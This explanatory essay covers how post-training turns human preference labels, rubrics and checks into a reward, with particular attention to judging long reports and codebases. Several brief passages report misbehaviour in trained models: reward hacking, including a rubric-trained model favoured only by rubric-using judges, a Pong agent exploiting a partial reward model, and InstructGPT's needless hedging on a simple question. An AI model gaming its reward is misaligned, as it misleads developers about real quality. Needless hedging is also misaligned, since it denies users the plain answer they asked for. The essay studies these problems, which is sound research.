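# How human judgements set the quality target for long AI outputs

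## How post-training turns judgements into a target

Post-training follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text and shapes how the model responds to requests. Developers show the model examples to imitate, and they also score its outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers call this score a reward. For a sum, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with a known one. A market analysis or a software design has no known answer, so the reward has to come from people, through their choices between outputs or through criteria that experts write down. Whatever the reward scores highly becomes the model's quality target, even if the developers didn't intend it.

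In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote them in February 2025 in response to the same request. One is in neat rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the idea that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a person can say which is better. A record of that choice is a preference label, and the person who makes the choice, whether a crowd worker or a domain expert, is a labeller.

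Both poems have eight lines, and a labeller can read them in under a minute. A long output, such as a report or a codebase, is one that a judge cannot fully read and check in the time allowed. Post-training uses the same method for short and long outputs, and its designers built that method for outputs that people could take in at a glance.

### Prediction, imitation and reward

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web, books and code. Lambert's talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states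 in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute, stopped after giving the name and the dates of his two terms.

Most post-training recipes start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Developers still train it to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good answers, and it picks up the format of answering along with some basic skills. This works only to the extent that somebody can supply good answers.

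Reinforcement learning removes that requirement. Sharon Zhou, in a series on post-training for O'Reilly, describes it as letting the model try things and telling it which attempts were better. The model in training, which engineers call the policy, generates one or more outputs for a request, and a scorer gives each output a numerical score. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring outputs more likely and those in low-scoring outputs less likely. The cycle repeats over many thousands of requests. In the standard set-up for language models, each output gets a single score, even if it is a thirty-page report, so the score doesn't distinguish the paragraph that earned it from the one with the error.

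### From video clips to InstructGPT

The idea of learning a reward from human choices is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players to pursue goals that are hard to write as a formula. This training needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. So the researchers asked people to compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The agent then learned from the model's predictions, which took almost no effort to produce, while people kept supplying new comparisons.

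Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in less than an hour. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Longer clips were more informative than shorter ones, but less informative per frame. Beyond a short settling-in period, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length.

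When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. It was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

In 2019, researchers began applying the method to language models, with summarisation among the early tests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

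The InstructGPT pipeline has three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, contractors ranked four to nine outputs from the team's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to give the preferred output in each pair the higher score. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO used the scores to update the fine-tuned model, so people influenced this step only through the reward model.

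The usual objective for that step has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* an output that the policy π generates for it, and *r* the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model as it was after imitation, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on outputs resembling those that people compared. Without it, training would steer the policy towards outputs that no labeller had seen and that happened to score well.

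The method worked very well by the measure the team had chosen. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. But the labels were noisy. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the team collected only one label for most comparisons to save money.

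*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that uses the same preference labels to train the policy directly. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Because the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, developers need neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop.

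### The target is what the reward scores

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to this answer. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so labellers may have favoured outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The team did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would mean that sensible instructions and sensible labelling led to unnecessary hedging.

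A developer's intention reaches a model indirectly. Someone writes it down as instructions, labellers interpret them, and a reward model generalises from the labellers' choices. The policy receives only the resulting number. For InstructGPT, the difference between the developers' intention and the training target was partly deliberate. The researchers asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Labellers also had to guess what users wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and themselves, and they claim nothing broader.

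The "quality target" is whatever the reward scores highly, which can differ from what the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants maintainable software and gives a labeller twenty minutes to compare two codebases. The label will reflect only what the labeller can find in that time, so it will miss problems in files they never opened. If a policy then gains reward while the real quality stays the same or gets worse, researchers call this reward hacking.

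### Three sources of reward

Preference labels were the main source of reward in 2022. By 2026 they were used alongside two other sources, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists all three as established forms of reinforcement learning for language models.

A preference label can reflect anything the labeller noticed, including qualities nobody thought to specify, such as tone or a well-chosen example, so preference labels can be used for almost any task. But a label doesn't record the labeller's reasons. A reward model trained on thousands of labels may have learned to reward sound argument or merely tidy headings, and its score doesn't show which. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes preference-based reward models as widely applicable but potentially opaque.

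Verifiable rewards come from a mechanical check, such as comparing a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem or running a test suite on a program. They are reliable only for what the check measures. A test suite can show whether a function returns the right value in the cases it covers, but not whether the next programmer will understand it.

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria that people or models write, usually for one request. A judge model (a language model acting as assessor) decides whether an output meets each criterion. Anyone can read the list to see what the target is, and rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that has no answer key. But training doesn't reward qualities missing from the list, and it gives the wrong reward when the judge model misapplies a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found cases in which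 judges using the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

Developers combine these sources. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* cites recent technical reports, including 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as a sign that rubric-guided and programmatic rewards matter in large-scale post-training. When the output is a report, a combined reward might include an automatic check that the cited documents exist, a rubric for coverage, and a preference-based score for the quality of the argument. Someone has to decide how much each part counts, and that weighting becomes part of the target.

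### Style and correctness

In the *RLHF Book*, Lambert draws a rough distinction between preference training and training with verifiable rewards. He describes the first as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a "smaller bump in capabilities". He says the second raises performance in domains where a program can check the answer.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes two answers to one question from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, before and after preference training. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs. The later one has similar information, but it is longer and adds numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length. One prompt proves little by itself, but the example fits a report by Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO improved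 their models' results with human judges and lowered their benchmark scores.

Training for style and training for correctness overlap. Lambert argues that style is bound up with information, since how something is explained affects what a reader learns. He also reports that the preference stage of Tülu 3 improved skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat. This may be partly because developers can pair a correct mathematical solution with an incorrect one, which makes the "preference" a judgement of correctness. Developers who use verifiable rewards may also want to reward style, consistency or length, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

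On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so its training changed the substance of its answers as well as their manner. But that training used both demonstrations and human preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects. This makes InstructGPT a weaker counterexample to the view that preference training changes only manner.

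The evidence better supports a distinction based on what the scorer could check. A preference label can teach correctness if the labeller verified the difference between the outputs, but it can reflect little more than presentation and general plausibility if the labeller only had time to skim. With long outputs, labellers usually only have time to skim unless developers do something to prevent it.

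### What developers have published

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these cases applies to a commercial model. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the "most opaque part" of modern post-training. A developer and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task and normally keep them private. Contracts often restrict the release of the data too.

There are exceptions. OpenAI published the full labelling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them; Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy. Anthropic showed the interface it used for its early models, which had an eight-point scale that allowed no ties. Among open models, Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of human preference data released with the collection method. The recipe for Tülu 3 is fully open, though other models wrote most of its demonstrations.

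Developers publish more about their intentions than about their labelling. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, sets out how its models should behave. Lambert complains that outsiders cannot trace how such a document shapes the labels, or how the labels shape the trained model, so they cannot tell whether the model reflects what labellers were supposed to reward. The public record for InstructGPT is unusually full, but it describes about 40 contractors judging mostly short answers in 2022. Leading laboratories do not normally disclose how long labellers now get with a report or a codebase, or what they are instructed to check.

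## Choosing what is compared, who compares it and how long they get

A developer who wants preference labels has to choose the labellers, what they look at, how they record a verdict, what written instructions they follow and how long they have. These decisions make little difference when the labellers are comparing two eight-line poems, but when they are comparing two market reports, each decision affects which qualities can influence the label, and so which qualities training can reinforce.

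### Whole outputs, excerpts, results and steps

The most natural unit to compare is the whole output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used it to test models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations. Professionals in the relevant occupation received the original request and its reference files (as many as 17), then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, such as slide decks or spreadsheets. A judge needs all of this material to tell whether a report answers the question, omits something the client needs, or reaches a conclusion its evidence supports.

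Labellers asked to judge a whole output may not do so. In *Preference Data*, Lambert warns of "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an output disproportionately influences the labeller's choice. A labeller who runs short of time with a forty-page report may in effect be judging its executive summary.

Excerpts make careful checking affordable. A labeller can look up every figure in two pages, and the developer gets many more labels for the same money. Excerpts work well for judging qualities that a reader can see locally, such as clear sentences or a correctly written function, but they hide relations between distant parts. Suppose a 10,000-word report contains two sentences, at random places, that contradict each other, and a developer cuts the report into ten excerpts of 1,000 words. A labeller who reads one excerpt has a 10% chance of seeing any particular sentence, but only a 1% chance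 of seeing both contradictory sentences. Even if ten labellers read a different excerpt each, covering the whole report, the two sentences will be in different excerpts 90% of the time, and no labeller will be able to notice the conflict.

An excerpt also can't show that the report never discusses competitors, makes the same point in three chapters, or uses "revenue" in two senses. In a codebase, the labeller can miss two functions that do the same job in different folders, or a change that breaks code in a file they never opened. Excerpts can make good work look bad too, because a term may seem undefined when its definition is ten pages earlier.

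A third option is to judge only the final result, such as a recommended price or the behaviour of a finished program. This is fast, but a right answer gets the same credit whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* when they built a set of human-checked preference pairs for Chinese legal tasks. Many of their questions asked only for a final answer, which could hide errors that the reasoning would reveal, so they rewrote most of the questions to ask for an analysis followed by the answer. Annotators judged mainly the answer, and compared the analyses only when the answers were close in quality.

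Developers can also collect a label for each step. In conversations, according to Lambert, labellers normally compare only the final replies, but some projects collect a preference at every turn and continue with the preferred reply. These labels let developers see where an output went wrong, which they can't learn from a single verdict on the whole. But the value of a step often depends on what comes later. A labeller who can judge whether a proposed software architecture looks sensible may not be able to tell whether it will still look sensible after another fifty files.

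### A choice, a grade, a score or an edit

Most developers train on relative judgements and treat any absolute scores they collect as supplementary. Christiano's team found that people compare more consistently than they score, and the same reasoning applies to text. However, Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If two reports contain the same false figure, comparing them does nothing to discourage the error.

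A choice between two options also carries at most one bit of information. That is reasonable for a few seconds spent watching a video clip, but a labeller who spends a day reading two codebases learns a great deal about both, and their choice captures almost none of it.

Graded preferences record a little more than a simple choice between two outputs. On a typical five-point scale, the labeller marks one output as much better or slightly better, or calls a tie. Developers often reduce the grades to a simple choice before training a reward model, as Lambert reports for the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, but they can first use the grades to discard doubtful labels. Slight preferences were less repeatable than strong ones in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information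 about them and one without. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked as much better, but in only 17 of the 29 they had marked as slightly better.

The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgements in which participants had preferred one side. The retest was small enough that the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance, although it is in the expected direction. Keeping only strong preferences also removes the pairs in which both outputs are about equally good, and those become more common as models improve.

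With ratings, labellers score each output separately, so they can read it once and the developer can pair it with any other output for the same request. One published method pairs the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. But one labeller may give a four to an output that another would give a three. A compromise is to show outputs side by side and still ask for a score for each. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* because earlier research had found that annotators agreed most when they saw several outputs and rated each one. The researchers showed only two outputs at a time because they expected five full texts to overload people.

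An edit is the most specific label, because the original and the corrected version form a pair that differs only where the labeller changed it. But editing takes more skill than comparing, since the labeller has to write a better version rather than just recognise one. Labellers also tend to correct the faults that they can patch. Given an hour with a badly organised report, a labeller will fix a wrong date and leave the organisation alone.

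Asking labellers for written reasons is a cheaper way to recover some of the information lost when they only choose between outputs. In GDPval, the professionals justified their rankings in detail, and Patwardhan and colleagues grouped these comments by why each model lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often because they failed to follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Win rates alone would not have shown this difference. When outputs are long, written reasons also give the developer some evidence of which parts the labeller read.

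### What labellers are told to do

Instructions to annotators can be very short. For *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long articles and hired annotators to check whether a judge model's preferences matched people's. The guidelines, which fit in a small box, told annotators to put themselves in the position of the person who made the request, choose A, B or a tie, and concentrate on correct content and proper use of any source materials. The team had added these priorities after a trial round. It also told annotators not to let length or formatting mislead them, which was sensible because reward models easily learn to favour length. The team did not compare annotators with and without this warning, so we don't know whether it changed their choices.

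Huang and colleagues wrote a more elaborate guideline for long outputs, and people compared responses only in the last step of their process. Annotators with legal knowledge first wrote a rubric for each question, working from a reference answer. For most tasks, a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then used the rubric to score responses from around thirty models on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave reasons. The researchers selected pairs in which the higher-scoring response led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. Finally, five master's students in law chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the student's choice matched the automatic one.

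The students worked from one sheet for short outputs and another for long ones. Both sheets instructed them to:

- judge mainly the final output, with the rubric as the primary basis for comparison;
- depart from the rubric if two responses were similar on its criteria but one had a clear fault, such as a serious professional error;
- compare the reasoning only when the final outputs were close, and penalise a response that gave none;
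- use a language model, if they wished, to help analyse a long question, but never to analyse the responses;
- explain in the notes if they thought a criterion was wrong.

Huang and colleagues used the long-output sheet for drafting tasks such as indictments and defence pleadings. Because these tasks had many criteria and extensive background material, annotators also received the judge model's scoring reasons for both responses and could use them as a reference.

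Letting annotators overrule a rubric that missed a serious mistake and giving them a place to report bad criteria are both well worth copying. The scoring reasons are more questionable. Under the sheet's rules, annotators could not ask a language model about the responses, but the scoring reasons on the same sheet were a language model's analysis of those responses. They also came from the model whose preference the annotators were supposed to verify.

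The results are what one would expect if the reasons had steered people, though they don't prove it. On drafting tasks, two independent annotators agreed in 96% of cases, and annotators agreed with the automatic preference in 90%. On the other four types of task, both figures were between 65% and 82%. Drafting tasks have the longest texts, and it would be surprising if those were the easiest to judge. Better rubrics or more obvious differences between drafts could also explain the high agreement, and the double check covered only 5% of the pairs, so the 96% figure is based on very few of them. A developer who wants to use this kind of help could test for steering by asking annotators for a verdict before and after they see the reasons, or by withholding the reasons from some annotators and comparing the verdicts.

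Even a careful annotation sheet can contain outdated instructions. Huang and colleagues had exempted drafting tasks from the rewriting that made responses begin with an analysis, but the sheet for long outputs still included an instruction to penalise responses without one.

### Crowd workers and experts

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law, through a freelancing site. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and had passed a paid trial. The experts read a question and two answers, taken from Reddit or generated by GPT-3, then chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The team compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions using a search engine.

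Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for crowd workers, and named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times, compared with 6. One expert rejected an explanation of baldness because it offered a single theory while the other covered hormonal and environmental causes, and noted that neither mentioned genetics. Crowd workers more often cited concision and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

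The difference is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The groups judged different questions and different systems. The experts also filled in a form with prompts to comment on factual errors and on whether each answer covered every aspect of the question, while the crowd workers' explanations were optional and about a quarter as long. Some of the experts' apparent concern for accuracy and completeness may have come from the form. If so, giving crowd workers the same form might produce some of the same concern and cost much less than hiring experts.

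Hosking and colleagues studied what crowd workers fail to notice. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several models. One group of workers rated the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they considered important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each output contained. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request lowered it much less.

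In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in either an authoritative and persuasive way or a cautious and uncertain one. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive text than for cautious text, so confident wording helped mistakes pass unnoticed. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation alone does not show that people reward confidence, since better answers may simply sound more confident, but it is harder to explain the missed errors that way.

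Inattention isn't a good explanation either. The researchers had mixed in responses written for a different request, and workers rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time. However, workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although pairing a text with the wrong request doesn't make it less true or less consistent. Their poor overall impression apparently lowered their ratings on the specific criteria, so a checklist alone may not make labellers judge each quality separately.

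All of these texts were short enough to read in full. Labellers can verify a smaller share of the claims in a long report, so tone and general impression will probably count for more, although the study did not test this. Hosking and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that the bias enters training. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating, but the models also differed in many other ways.

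Professional judges respond to presentation as well as substance. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1 the best of the models tested and judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than a human professional's. It stood out for appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Rewarding appearance need not be a bias, since a client would also mind an ugly slide deck, but it means that a quality target set by experts will not reflect accuracy alone.

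The comparisons were blind in that nobody told the experts the source of each deliverable. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the content, and some models' outputs had recognisable features. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Developers must also choose whether the judge should be the person who made the request. Participants in the retest study judged answers to their own questions, so they knew what they had wanted, whereas most InstructGPT labellers had to guess. But people who judge answers to their own requests may prefer one that flatters or agrees with them. Lambert lists this among the unsettled questions of preference collection.

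### What 10,000 hours buy

The longer the outputs, the fewer comparisons labellers can complete in a given time. The estimates here assume that labellers read prose at 240 words a minute and code at 400 lines an hour, and that they read both outputs once before choosing. These speeds are round numbers rather than measured values, and labellers who read half as fast would complete half as many comparisons.

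| What labellers compare | Time to read both once | Comparisons in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two 200-word answers | 1 minute 40 seconds | 360,000 |
| Two 10,000-word reports | 83 minutes | 7,200 |
| Two 20,000-line codebases | 100 hours | 100 |

The first figure is more than enough to train a reward model the way OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which used about 33,000 prompts. A hundred comparisons are too few for that. Unless developers split the work into parts that people can judge, they could at most use the comparisons to check a cheaper measure of code quality.

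Capping the time doesn't solve this. In twenty minutes, a labeller can read about a quarter of two 10,000-word reports, but only 133 of the 40,000 lines in two 20,000-line codebases, or about 0.3%.

Measured times suggest that the table is too optimistic. The answers that Xu and colleagues call "long-form" averaged only about 100 words, so a pair takes about 50 seconds to read at the assumed speed. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, including writing a justification of about 170 words. At that pace, 10,000 hours would be enough for 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons, compared with 720,000 based on reading speed alone. If experts examined 10,000-word reports as thoroughly, and the time grew in proportion to length, each comparison would take 25 to 50 hours, and 10,000 hours would be enough for 200 to 400 comparisons.

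Nobody in these studies worked that way on long material. In Huang and colleagues' project, human verification took 560 hours for 1,331 final pairs, or about 25 minutes for each pair they kept. The time for each pair they examined was shorter, because they discarded some. The professionals in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison on average, while the tasks took an expert an average of seven hours to complete. An hour is enough for a serious review but not for repeating the work, so reviewers could easily miss an error buried in a calculation.

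Even so, evaluating a single model took more than 1,980 expert hours. Patwardhan and colleagues generated three deliverables per model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons averaging more than an hour each. Ten thousand hours would be enough for five models at most, with none left for training.

Developers can get more pairs from the same budget by asking for rankings. A labeller who ranks nine 10,000-word reports on the same request reads 90,000 words, which takes six and a quarter hours, and the ranking yields 36 pairs. The budget then produces 57,600 pairs instead of 7,200. However, these pairs come from only 1,600 requests, and they are not independent, because misreading one report affects all eight pairs that include it. The labeller also has to keep nine reports in mind. InstructGPT's labellers could do this with short answers,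 but probably no one could do it well with reports.

Having several labellers compare each pair leaves time for fewer pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on short summaries, compared labellers' choices with the researchers' own. Taking the majority choice of three labellers instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. With 10,000-word reports, using three labellers per pair would reduce the number of pairs labelled in the same hours from 7,200 to 2,400. That is a large loss for a training set in return for five percentage points, but it may well be worthwhile for a small set used to evaluate a model or a judge.

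### What agreement figures measure

Researchers usually report how often labellers agree as evidence that their labels are reliable. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two people make the same choice. Its weakness is that people who choose at random also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs and agree on 75, and each picks output A half the time. By chance, they would both pick A in 25% of cases and both pick B in another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which means the labellers achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

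The same percentage agreement can give a very different kappa. If both labellers pick A 80% of the time, perhaps because A comes from a much stronger model, they will agree by chance 68% of the time. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of only 0.22. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction when there are more than two labellers.

The studies use different measures and different kinds of judge, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

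| Study | Who judged what | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors, mostly short answers | About 73% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers, short summaries | 72% |
| Xu and colleagues | Experts, answers of about 100 words | Fleiss' kappa 0.40 to 0.65, depending on field |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals, work deliverables | 70.8%, with half credit when only one judge calls a tie |
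| Huang and colleagues | Law students, legal responses | 79% |
| Lei and colleagues | Hired annotators, long-form writing | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people after three days, chat answers | 68% |

If labellers choose each side equally often, InstructGPT's 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, within the range Xu and colleagues found for experts. The kappa of 0.69 for long-form writing would mean about 85% agreement in a balanced choice without ties, and somewhat less with ties. Cohen's kappa is defined for two people, but Lei and colleagues used five people per pair, so they presumably averaged it. On these numbers, agreement does not fall as the work gets longer.

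Agreement depends heavily on how different the two outputs are. In the study of summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one was a human-written reference and the other came from a weaker model. This gap, among the same people doing the same task, is wider than most of the gaps between studies. In GDPval, experts likewise agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with a clear difference in score, which probably made agreement easier to reach.

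High agreement also doesn't show that the labellers are right. If they all read the opening pages of a report and skip the appendix, they can agree perfectly and all miss that the appendix contradicts the rest. The crowd workers' shared tendency to overlook errors in assertive text also raises agreement. For long outputs, a developer therefore needs a separate test of accuracy. The developer could plant known errors in some of the outputs, including contradictions between distant sections, and count how many the labellers find.

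Low human agreement also makes automated judges look better than they are. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval matched the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Coming close to the experts' rate is a modest achievement, because that rate is itself low on a scale where random choices between two options would score 50%.

### When experts disagree

Two competent readers can see the same strengths and weaknesses in a pair of answers but weigh them differently, for example when one answer is more complete and the other is easier to follow. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that disagreement between their experts was "not a failure" by one of them to evaluate properly. They conclude that overall quality is the wrong thing to ask about, and recommend judging qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately.

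*LFQA-E* (2024), which introduces another benchmark for long answers, takes nearly the opposite view of the same data. It objects that the experts had no reference answers to compare against, and calls evaluation without clear criteria "inherently unreliable". On this reading, much of the disagreement is error that a better procedure would remove.

The summarisation study gives this second view some support. After researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. Discussion would be unlikely to remove so much disagreement if most of it came from fixed differences in values. More probably, one person had missed something or had understood the task differently. But people can also agree because they defer to a confident colleague, so the 95% figure is likely to overstate how much of the disagreement was error.

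The three-day retest is more direct evidence, because a person's values rarely change in three days. Participants chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Some of the other 24 may have been shifts to "about the same" rather than reversals, and ten people judging everyday chat answers provide only weak evidence about reports. Still, the result shows that labellers could often disagree without holding different views. A labeller who has a settled preference about every pair but records the wrong side 20% of the time would match their own earlier choices 68% of the time, since the two records agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). Two labellers with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time, only slightly less often than the professionals in GDPval did.

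A developer can't tell from an agreement figure alone whether the GDPval experts all wanted the same thing. To find out, the developer has to give some labellers the same pair twice, without telling them, and compare how often they contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. None of the studies of long work did this. Software maintainers are inconsistent too, so the test would be just as useful for code.

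Annotators disagree for different reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy. Random slips cancel out when several people label the same pair, and annotators who miss a fact need more time or a reference document. But if two experts disagree about whether a board paper should be thorough or brief, a majority vote only records which taste was more common among the people hired. In the Writing-RL check, a vote of three to two produced the same label as a vote of five to zero. A developer who keeps the individual votes and written reasons can see the dispute and settle it openly in the instructions.

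## Helping people judge work too long to read

A developer who can't pay labellers to read long outputs in full can divide the work into pieces small enough to judge, or give the labellers an assistant, usually a language model, that points out likely faults. OpenAI tried both between 2021 and 2024. Later studies have examined whether people who get such help still use their own judgement.

### Cutting a book into pieces

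In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Their labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as they needed for one piece of the task when it was divided up.

A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. An average book gave about 200 passages, and the model summarised each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined consecutive summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which gave about 20 new summaries per book. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the whole book. At every level, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, so it had some of the preceding story.

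Labellers did much the same job at each level. They wrote some summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its outputs, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team asked for summaries that were accurate and coherent and covered what mattered. At higher levels, it also asked for larger themes rather than a list of events. Labellers had to judge each summary for its length, so that they didn't prefer a longer one just because it contained more.

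Labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had received at that step. This was the book's original text at the lowest level and a set of the model's own summaries at every higher level, where labellers did not go back to the book.

Checking one particular book this way takes longer than reading it. Labellers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it, so all 200 passages would take over 13 hours. The procedure saves time when people label only a sample of the tasks. The tasks resemble each other, so a model trained on some of them improves on the rest. Training only on the opening group of passages and the summary that joined them worked about as well as training on tasks from the whole book. Decomposition therefore suits a developer who is training a model much better than one who has to approve a specific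 report.

For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other person's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

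### How errors pass upwards

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single step, because they contained errors from every level below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would read about a proposal and correctly mark a summary that repeated it as faithful to the input, so training would reward the model for preserving the mistake.

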